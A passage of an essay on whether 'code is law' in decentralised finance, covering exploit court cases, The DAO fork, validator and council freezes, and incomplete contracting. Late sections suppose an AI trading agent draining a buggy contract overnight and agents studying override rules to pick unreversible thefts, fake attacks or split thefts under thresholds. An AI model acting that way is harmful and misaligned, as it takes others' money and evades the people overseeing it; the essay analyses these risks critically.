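The lack of a judge matters because the line between an exploit and an ordinary trade depends on what the designer intended. Arbitrageurs also take money from the people who supply a pool, and liquidators take it from borrowers, yet designers welcome both. If a court can condemn a trade because the designer didn't intend it, traders have to guess the intentions of programmers who may be anonymous. Designers also have an incentive to describe their intentions in whatever way helps recover the money.

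### Whether users consent to what nobody foresaw

The first premise is usually true, but people don't necessarily understand code just because it is public. Balancer's rounding flaw was publicly visible for four years, and auditors who noticed a version of it couldn't tell whether it was dangerous. Cohney and Hoffman (2020) describe Edgeware, a blockchain project whose investors had committed about $300 million by July 2019. A programmer then found that one line of the code would have let an attacker freeze investors' money permanently, and remarked that even well-tested software will almost always contain bugs.

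A defender of the second premise can reply that people often consent to losses they didn't foresee. Poker players accept that they may lose to a hand they never imagined. But they have agreed only to the risk of losing at poker, which doesn't include losing to somebody who has spotted a printing defect on the backs of the cards, even though the cards were in plain view.

People can know about a danger without consenting to it. A US judge made this point in November 2026 in the case of the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who had set a trap for sandwich bots. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, she said that no trader who puts a transaction in the public queue would agree to be the victim of a sandwich attack. If traders don't consent to attacks that happen tens of thousands of times a month, it is hard to see how Balancer's depositors consented to a flaw whose danger its developers and auditors had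 missed.

Consent is more plausible for professionals. A firm that runs sandwich bots studies the code for a living and knows that its rivals do too, so it has probably accepted more of the risk than someone who deposited their savings because they trusted a website.

### Whether code needs interpretation

The third premise is attractive because a program seems to have only one meaning. Grimmelmann argues that it has one meaning only because people have agreed on how to run it. For example, the expression 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7.15 and 1.5 in Python 3.7.1. Both answers are correct, because the result depends on which version people mean by "Python", and nothing written in the program can determine that.

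The same is true of blockchains. In 2017, Bitcoin's users disagreed about how large a block could be, and the ledger split in two. A 32-megabyte block is valid on Bitcoin Cash, one of the resulting blockchains, but invalid on the other, which kept the name Bitcoin. Grimmelmann writes that meanings in ordinary language drift slowly, while blockchain languages hardly drift but have "occasional earthquakes" when a community changes the rules.

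Contracts about the outside world also need an oracle, a person or data feed that reports what happened there. Grimmelmann recalls a lawsuit over 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken, in which the buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds suitable for frying and the seller thought it meant any chicken. Putting the sale on a blockchain wouldn't have avoided the dispute, because whoever ran the oracle would have had to decide what counted as chicken.

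Grimmelmann refutes the claim that code can't be ambiguous, but his argument does little to help the victims of most exploits. He accepts that once people have settled on a particular version of the language, a program's meaning is far more definite than that of ordinary prose. A defender of "code is law" can say that users agreed to the version running that day. In most exploits, both sides agree about what the code did. They disagree about whether the exploiter may keep the money, which is a question about the agreement around the code.

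### Whether the code is the whole agreement

Some protocols have tried to make the third premise true by declaring it. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016, published terms under which no other document could add obligations "beyond those set forth in The DAO's code". But that declaration was an English sentence in a document separate from the code. It also referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and Grimmelmann points out that there were soon two Ethereum blockchains, because users split over whether to reverse an exploit of the fund. Moving the declaration into the code wouldn't help, because anyone who doubts that the code is final has the same reason to doubt a declaration written in it.

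Most protocols come with user guides, websites, audit reports and programmers' comments as well as code. Cohney and Hoffman call this collection a contract stack and argue that courts should read the code together with the rest of it. Under that approach, the comment in Balancer's code that the effect of rounding should be "minimal" would be evidence of what users had agreed to.

Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, notes that scholars still disagree about whether using a smart contract always creates a legal contract, and whether the code is comparable to a written contract. If using the code doesn't create a legal contract, the code can't be the entire contract.

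Grimmelmann also mentions a broader objection, shared by several writers including Werbach and Cornell (2017), that even flawless automatic enforcement may not be what people want from an agreement. Vague terms are easier to write, and they leave both sides room to adjust when something unexpected happens, such as an exploit, which is an extreme case.

### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading protocol. He traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, MNGO, and then borrowed against holdings whose value depended on that price. He openly described this as a successful and legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

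In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, which has nothing to do with code. On the third charge he acquitted Eisenberg outright. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision, and he found no evidence of one. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out his two main reasons:

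- **Eisenberg hadn't promised to repay.** Mango had no terms of service, only a function with the label "borrow". The judge wrote that the label could just as well have been "access collateral".
- **He hadn't lied about his collateral.** Mango's program measured its value automatically, so he made no claim about it.

Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also argue that the setting was not special, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people could change or pause Mango's program, as they did after the exploit. Eisenberg's acquittal still stood in November 2026, when the judge in the Peraire-Bueno case reached a similar conclusion.

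The prosecutors have the stronger argument about the user guide, which is the kind of document that belongs in a contract stack. Their point about banks is weaker. A loan applicant usually fills in and signs a form, so an applicant who lies has made a false statement to somebody. Eisenberg, by contrast, pressed a button, and the program looked up the price itself.

Even this ruling doesn't establish that whatever the code permits is allowed. To raise the price of MNGO, Eisenberg also bought it on other exchanges, whose traders had never agreed to Mango's code. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market and didn't treat Mango's design as relevant.

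### A false signature that nobody checked

The Peraire-Bueno brothers took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds in April 2023. They used a flaw in a MEV-Boost relay, which was supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator had committed to it. The reports by BTC-ECHO and by UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) give the steps:

1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions in the public queue, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block. The bots saw large purchases coming and arranged to buy the same tokens first.
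2. The relay offered the validator a block containing the bots' trades. The validator signed a commitment to it with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid.
3. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the block's contents.
4. The network rejected the invalid block. The brothers then built another, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens.
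5. The bots bought at inflated prices and were left with nearly worthless tokens.

Ethereum penalized the validator about 1 ether for signing two blocks in the same slot. This complicates the claim that the code permitted the scheme, because nothing in the code shows whether the penalty was a punishment for breaking a rule or the price of an option that happened to be worth $25 million.

The first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and of conspiring to commit fraud and money laundering. She held that the bait wasn't a false statement, because sending a transaction to the queue isn't a promise that it will end up in a block. The zeros in the signature were false, but the relay never checked them, so they couldn't have affected what it did. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum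 as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

The acquittal should be final, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government can't appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury. The government could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had already convicted him, so a successful appeal would only restore the verdict.

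Supporters of the brothers welcomed the ruling as a defeat for what Protos calls the "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh, of the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, had worried that this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. But Clarke decided only whether the evidence proved the charges. She expressly left open whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed a crime that prosecutors hadn't charged.

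An odd consequence of the two acquittals is that it is harder to convict someone of defrauding a protocol if the protocol asks its users for fewer promises and checks fewer of their statements. Mango could have asked borrowers to promise repayment, and the relay could have checked two more fields. Both judges also stressed the lack of terms of use, which a designer can fix by writing a page of them in ordinary prose. Some designers may not want to, since publishing terms suggests that somebody is in charge and can be sued.

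### Charges that don't depend on a lie

Prosecutors can also bring charges other than fraud. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian who was then at large. It accuses him of taking about $65 million from two protocols, Indexed Finance in 2021 and KyberSwap in 2023, with trades that he knew would make their contracts miscalculate. It also accuses him of attempted extortion, alleging that he offered to return about half of KyberSwap's money in exchange for control of the protocol.

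One of the charges is causing unauthorized damage to a computer, which doesn't require a false statement. A court trying it would have to decide whether Medjedovic was authorized to do what he did. That is much closer to the question behind "code is law", because the obvious defense is that a public contract authorizes anyone to send it any input it accepts.

Some defendants dispute who carried out an exploit rather than whether it was legitimate. In September 2026, prosecutors told a Manhattan jury that a cybersecurity consultant had exploited bugs to take around $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, the defense argued that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard".

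### What the programmer knew

Singapore's highest court approached the problem through the law of mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the outside prices that its own trading program needed, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it had too little data. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them from B2C2 at around 250 times the going rate.

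Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew of the mistake.

Programs like B2C2's have no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority of the court looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he had expected the fallback price to apply only when a counterparty was mistaken, and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran out. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, and no further appeal was possible.

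One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

This case comes closer than the others to a "code is law" result, since B2C2 had the right to keep a windfall from a malfunction. But B2C2 won because of Quoine's written terms and the innocence of B2C2's programmer. If he had planned for the malfunction, B2C2 might have lost, even with the same code and the same trades.

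### When nobody knew

The majority's test suits a program that does only what its programmer told it to do, but an AI agent may find a flaw that no person has noticed. Suppose somebody gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to earn a good return. While its owner sleeps, the agent discovers a contract function that credits the caller with extra tokens, much like the one that agents found in the search by Xiao and colleagues. It calls the function 500 times and has $2 million by morning. The company that trained the model knew nothing about this contract.

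If the court looks for a person who knew about the mistake, it won't find one, so the owner keeps the money. Owners would then be safest if they supervised their agents as little as possible and never read the logs.

A court could avoid this by requiring only more general knowledge. An owner who tells an agent to search thousands of contracts for flaws and drain the flawed ones intends the exploit without knowing where it will happen, just as someone who sends a burglar to find an unlocked house intends the burglary. The owner who asked for a good return is harder to judge. Published tests already show that agents can find and exploit flaws in contracts, so it will be increasingly hard for an owner who sets no limits to claim surprise.

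Lord Mance's approach applies even if nobody knew of the mistake, because it depends on how a reasonable person would see the trade. A price 250 times too high or a function that pays out 500 times for nothing is easy to recognize as a mistake, but a slightly generous price is not. The approach would also take away some of the certainty that attracted traders to code.

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, and these records might also help. In Chen's experiments, some agents explained that they were letting the poorest agent fail. An entry such as "this looks like a bug, so repeat the call before someone fixes it" would be fairly strong evidence that the agent had recognized a mistake. The law already attributes employees' knowledge to their companies, and a court could extend this to agents. However, a written explanation may not reflect what produced the behavior, and developers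 could train agents to omit such remarks.

Punishing the owner is also a separate question from recovering the money. Nobody should go to prison for fraud over something they neither intended nor knew about. But a bank that pays money into the wrong account can usually recover it from a customer who did nothing wrong, and a court could treat the $2 million in a similar way. By morning the trades are over, so under the majority's test in *Quoine* it is too late for the owner's knowledge to matter. But the owner's position changes if they read the log and then move the money out of reach, because they now know what happened.

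## Who can overrule the code, and what that power costs

Courts decide after an exploit whether the person who took the money may keep it, but a designer has to decide long before then whether anyone will be able to take it back. People can answer these two questions independently. Someone who considers the Balancer exploit theft may still want a protocol that no person can interfere with, and a believer in "code is law" may happily use a contract with a pause switch, because the switch is in the code.

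An override is a change to an outcome of the code by a court or by people with power over the system. The main forms differ in who acts and how much they can change.

| Form | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause switch | A key holder or small committee | Stop a contract's functions, but not return money that has left |
| Upgrade key | Whoever holds the key | Replace a contract's code, and so redirect everything in it |
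| Issuer's freeze | The company behind a token | Block that token at chosen addresses |
| Emergency council | A group chosen in advance | Whatever the network's rules allow, which may be anything |
| Freeze by validators | Enough validators acting together | Keep an address's transactions out of new blocks |
| Rewritten ledger | Everyone who installs the new software | Move balances or cancel past transactions |
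| Court order | A judge | Compel people within the court's reach to use one of the other powers |

Designers can also make a power expire. Balancer's developers could pause each pool only for a limited time after its launch, so that users wouldn't have to trust them forever. Many of the pools drained in the November 2025 attack were past that limit, and the developers could pause only the newer ones.

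### The DAO

The best-known override followed the exploit of The DAO, an Ethereum investment fund whose terms said its code was the whole agreement. A German company, Slock.it, wrote the code. In the spring of 2016 the fund collected about 12 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up about 14% of all ether. Investors received tokens and voted on which projects to finance. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new fund called a child DAO.

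A reentrancy flaw in the split function let an investor claim the same share repeatedly. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used it to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth between $50 million and $70 million, into a child DAO. The code barred withdrawals from a new child DAO for about four weeks, so everyone else had until mid-July to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's immediate reach.

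Ethereum's users debated three options:

- **Do nothing.** The attacker would keep the ether.
- **Freeze it.** Miners, who then produced the blocks, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs.
- **Give it back.** New software would move the ether to a contract that refunded investors, at one ether per 100 tokens.

Developers had already released software for the freeze when researchers found a flaw in it. A miner would have to run a transaction to learn whether it involved The DAO, and if it did, discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could therefore keep miners busy for free by sending long calculations that ended with a call to The DAO. The developers dropped the freeze, which left a choice between refunding the money and doing nothing.

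In a nonbinding poll on CarbonVote, about 87% of the ether-weighted votes favored the refund. Voters used only about 5.5% of all ether, so supporters' votes represented less than 5% of the total. The outcome depended on which software people ran, and on July 20 most miners and users switched to the version with the refund. The new software moved balances without the signatures that the rules normally require. The earlier transactions stayed in the ledger, although people often describe the change as a rollback of the blockchain.

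A minority kept running the old software, and their blockchain became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had held ether before the split now had the same number of coins on both chains. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the 3.6 million coins.

Supporters of the refund argued that investors had never agreed to this use of the code, and that the ether was still in the child DAO, so returning it would hurt only the attacker. They also worried about an anonymous thief owning more than 4% of all ether, because Ethereum planned to replace miners with validators whose influence would depend on their deposits.

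Opponents replied that Ethereum had advertised applications that run "exactly as programmed". Ethereum itself had worked correctly, and the mistake was in one fund's contract, so they saw the refund as a bailout for that fund's investors, some of whom were close to Ethereum's developers. They also expected governments and other victims to ask for more exceptions after the first.

Both sides had a point, but unlike most overrides, the split protected the losing side. Nobody had to accept the refund, and those who refused it kept their coins on a working blockchain. This protection is probably weaker today because much of the money on Ethereum is now in tokens that companies promise to redeem for dollars, and after another split a company would redeem them on only one of the two chains.

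Ethereum's users have been less willing to help since. In November 2017, somebody accidentally destroyed shared code that many wallets made by the company Parity relied on, which locked up about 514,000 ether. In a poll the following year, about 55% of the votes opposed restoring the code.

### Validators who step in

Newer blockchains have intervened faster. In May 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty arithmetic check to take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators trapped the other $162 million by ignoring transactions from the attacker's two addresses. Every transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the total deposits, so validators with slightly over a third can block one.

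Returning the money required a vote on new software that would let a designated address act in the attacker's name for two specified transactions. Validators with 90.9% of the deposits voted yes. Sui's ordinary users had a say only through the validators they had entrusted with their coins.

After the Balancer exploit, Berachain's validators halted their network and changed its software before restarting it. The operator of a trading bot then returned the roughly $12.8 million that the bot had taken on Berachain. In December 2025, Gnosis Chain adopted software that recovered about $9.4 million. Ethereum, where Balancer's users had lost the most, didn't intervene. Halting a network also stops payments between people who have never used the exploited exchange.

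### Arbitrum's council

The rollup Arbitrum has a standing Security Council for emergencies. The council has 12 elected members, and nine of them must sign any action. In 2026 it twice took ether from an attacker, first in April.

The attack began at a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge carried rsETH, a token that Kelp DAO issues against deposits of ether. It was supposed to release rsETH on Ethereum only after the same amount had been destroyed on another blockchain. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, reports that the bridge released 116,500 rsETH without that happening. The attackers used most of these tokens as collateral on the lending protocol Aave and borrowed more than 82,000 ether against them.

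According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council then froze 30,766 ether in three steps, which ran as a single action:

1. It upgraded the Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a message in another address's name.
2. It used the function to order a transfer in the attacker's name, to an address from which only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can release the money.
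3. It restored the contract's original code.

The attackers signed nothing. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial". Council member Griff Green said the members had debated it for "countless hours", according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). The council needs nine signatures, so having exactly nine doesn't show that members were divided, although Bitcoinist reads it that way.

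The freeze came three days after the attack, but Aave Labs estimated that releasing the ether would take about 49 days of discussion, votes and waiting periods. Most of the token holders' delegates wanted to release it, and more than 90% of the votes in a non-binding poll were in favor, as cryptonewz (2026) reported. The delegates disagreed over who should benefit. One wanted Arbitrum's users repaid in full before anyone on other blockchains received a share, because Arbitrum had frozen the money. The proposal included only a commitment to "neutral and non-discriminatory" use of it.

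The people who could overrule the code also wanted protection from lawsuits. Aave Labs offered to cover council members' legal costs and liabilities without a cap, even for gross negligence, but not for fraud or willful misconduct. Delegates complained that the offer didn't directly cover them, even though they would be the ones voting.

Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, then claimed the ether on behalf of people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, which the company behind the bridge's software had blamed for the attack. He served the DAO with a notice forbidding it to move the ether. His clients' claim depends on the ether belonging to North Korea and not to the people it came from. On May 8, a New York judge allowed token holders to vote on sending the ether to Aave Labs' US company. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the amended proposal, explains that the restriction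 would still apply to the ether there, and that the judge had left open whether victims could have it.

The council may not have expected this consequence of intervening. If nobody can move stolen funds, a court has nobody to give orders to. Once the funds are frozen, a court can reach them, and outside creditors can compete with the victims for them. Patti (2026), in *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets*, reports a similar contest over $344 million in frozen dollar tokens that US authorities had linked to Iran.

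The council used the same method again on October 30, after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The thieves apparently got in through an engineer's laptop, not by exploiting public code. The council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by December 2, voters had cast 160.6 million votes for returning the funds, above the required 150 million. Voting was to close two days later, followed by a delay of at least 18 days.

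Courts had also become involved. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* says that an Abu Dhabi injunction named the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets, and that Binance must surrender the money if a court finds that somebody else is entitled to it. According to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*, about $825 million in other tokens from the theft fell under both the Abu Dhabi order and a US forfeiture case. The Abu Dhabi court resolved the overlap by giving US orders priority.

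### How likely reversal has to be

Overrides might also discourage exploits in the first place. Suppose an exploit would bring in 100 and costs 10 to find and carry out. If somebody will reverse it with probability r, the attacker expects to make

> 100 × (1 − r) − 10

This is positive only if r is below 0.9. More generally, for an exploit that brings in V and costs c, the prospect of reversal deters a purely selfish attacker only if r > 1 − c/V.

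The same formula works if r is the share of the money that an attacker expects to lose. The table shows the shares from some well-known cases, and what an exploit worth 100 and costing 10 would earn at each share.

| | Taken | Frozen or recovered | Share | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | All, on the main chain | 100% | −10 |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | 73% | 17 |
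| Balancer, 2025 | $125 million | $45 million | 36% | 54 |
| Kelp DAO, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% | 66 |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% | 48 |

The Kelp figures come from The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* and cover only that freeze. The Binance figures come from IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Only The DAO's case exceeds 90%, and it depended on a lock that kept the ether in place for weeks. People also thought these cases justified an emergency response. The median exploit in Huang and colleagues' data took $49,000, and 12 council members are very unlikely to debate for hours over that amount, so the share for a typical exploit is probably close to zero.

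Falling costs make deterrence harder still. If AI agents cut the cost of the exploit from 10 to 1, the chance of reversal has to exceed 99% to deter an attacker. Punishment can partly make up for a lower chance of reversal. At Binance's 42% and the original cost of 10, an attacker who also expects punishment equivalent to a loss of more than 48 would do better not to attack.

So the case for overrides rests mainly on getting money back for victims, and only weakly on deterrence.

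### What the same power can do to honest users

The function that moved the attacker's ether could have moved anyone's. In a reply to the Arbitrum Security Council's notice, Robby Greenfield approved of the rescue but pointed out that the power to impersonate an address "is not scoped to recovery". The council later removed the function, but it could restore it with the same nine signatures.

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but rescue slower. Suppose a council has 12 members. In a real emergency, each member has a 90% chance of being reachable and willing to sign. Separately, each has a 10% chance of being corrupt or having had their key stolen.

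| Signatures needed | Chance that a real rescue gets enough | Chance that bad signers have enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost 100% | 1 in 9 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 9 | 97% | 1 in 6 million |
| 12 | 28% | 1 in a trillion |

Seven to nine signatures look like a good compromise, but the calculation assumes that members fail independently. If all 12 use the same wallet software, one flaw in it could expose every key. One government could also pressure all the members who live in its territory.

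Delaying an upgrade involves a similar trade-off, because it lets users who object withdraw their money first but gives an attacker the same opportunity. Arbitrum deals with this by freezing money quickly and releasing it slowly. A mistaken freeze keeps an honest user from their money for several weeks, while a mistaken transfer might lose them all of it. Several weeks can still ruin somebody with a loan to repay, and delegates worried that this could happen to Aave's users. A designer could make freezes lapse automatically, but they would have to last longer than the roughly 49 days a release takes, or the attacker could just wait for them to end.

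Designers can also limit what the power covers. A switch that only pauses withdrawals for three days is much less dangerous than a key that can replace the code, but it also allows fewer rescues. The Arbitrum council, for example, could move the ether only because it could add a new function.

Even an override that nobody abuses can do harm by making people less careful. Suppose an extra audit costs a developer 1 and lowers the chance of losing 100 from 5% to 3%. The audit saves 2 on average, so it's worth buying. But if the developer expects validators to recover 60% of any loss, the audit saves only 0.8, which is less than it costs. Depositors who expect a rescue likewise have less reason to ask whether anyone has checked the code. Making developers bear part of the loss would preserve some of their incentive to prevent it. Cetus, for example, had to use its own reserves and a loan to cover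 what Sui's validators couldn't recover.

### Contracts that can't cover everything

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and describing every possibility would take more effort than it's worth. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide in the cases a contract leaves out. On a blockchain, the holder of an upgrade key has that right. If nobody holds such a key, the first to find a gap in the code in effect decides what happens.

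*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI agents. A designer tells an agent what to do by giving it a reward function, a formula that scores results. The paper treats the reward function as an incomplete contract, because designers leave things out of it for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid only for carrying boxes would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker knows that the employer, other people and perhaps a court would disapprove of breaking one. Norms and law supply the term missing from the contract.

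Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build agents that can also fill gaps in a contract, by predicting what a community would regard as allowed and acting on that prediction. Such an agent would notice that nobody meant a contract to pay the caller 500 times for nothing, and would not take the money. Nobody would need an override, because the agent would fill the gap before any harm occurred.

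This works best when the agent serves the person whose intentions matter, as with the robot, whose owner also owns the vase. An agent that trades on a blockchain usually serves someone the protocol's designer doesn't know, and that owner may want the money. Such an agent can understand what the community would think without respecting it. Human workers also avoid breaking vases partly because they could lose their jobs, and an agent with an anonymous owner has little to lose. Norms would probably need enforcement here, which again means freezes and courts.

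### Agents that read the override

An agent that can predict how a community will respond to an exploit can pick exploits that the community won't reverse. This is the main objection to relying on overrides when the participants read the rules. The override is part of the shared mechanism, so agents can study it and plan around it.

People already move money into currencies that are harder to freeze. Companies can freeze the dollar tokens they issue, but bitcoin and ether have no such issuer. IBTimes UK reports that the Binance thieves still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies after the freezes. They had also converted about 80% of the stolen SOL, another currency, into bitcoin to avoid a freeze, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026).

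An override can also be exploited. Beanstalk's emergency route was meant to let its community act quickly, but the attacker used it to take the treasury. The proposed freeze of The DAO would have let anyone burden Ethereum's miners without paying fees. An agent could bet against a token, then fake an attack so that the developers pause the contract and the price drops. It could also send a little stolen money to a competitor's address and hope that a hasty council freezes everything there.

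After the April freeze, several people on Arbitrum's forum asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act. Honest users would benefit from knowing them, but attackers could use precise conditions to plan thefts that wouldn't trigger a response. If the council announced that it would step in only for thefts above $10 million, an agent could take $9 million from each of ten contracts.

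A designer can lessen this problem by specifying exactly what the council may do but letting it judge what counts as an emergency. Attackers gain little from knowing that a freeze needs nine signatures, lasts at most 90 days and can't send money to a council member, and these limits protect everyone else. Users still have to trust the council's judgment about emergencies, though many of them came to a blockchain to avoid that kind of trust.
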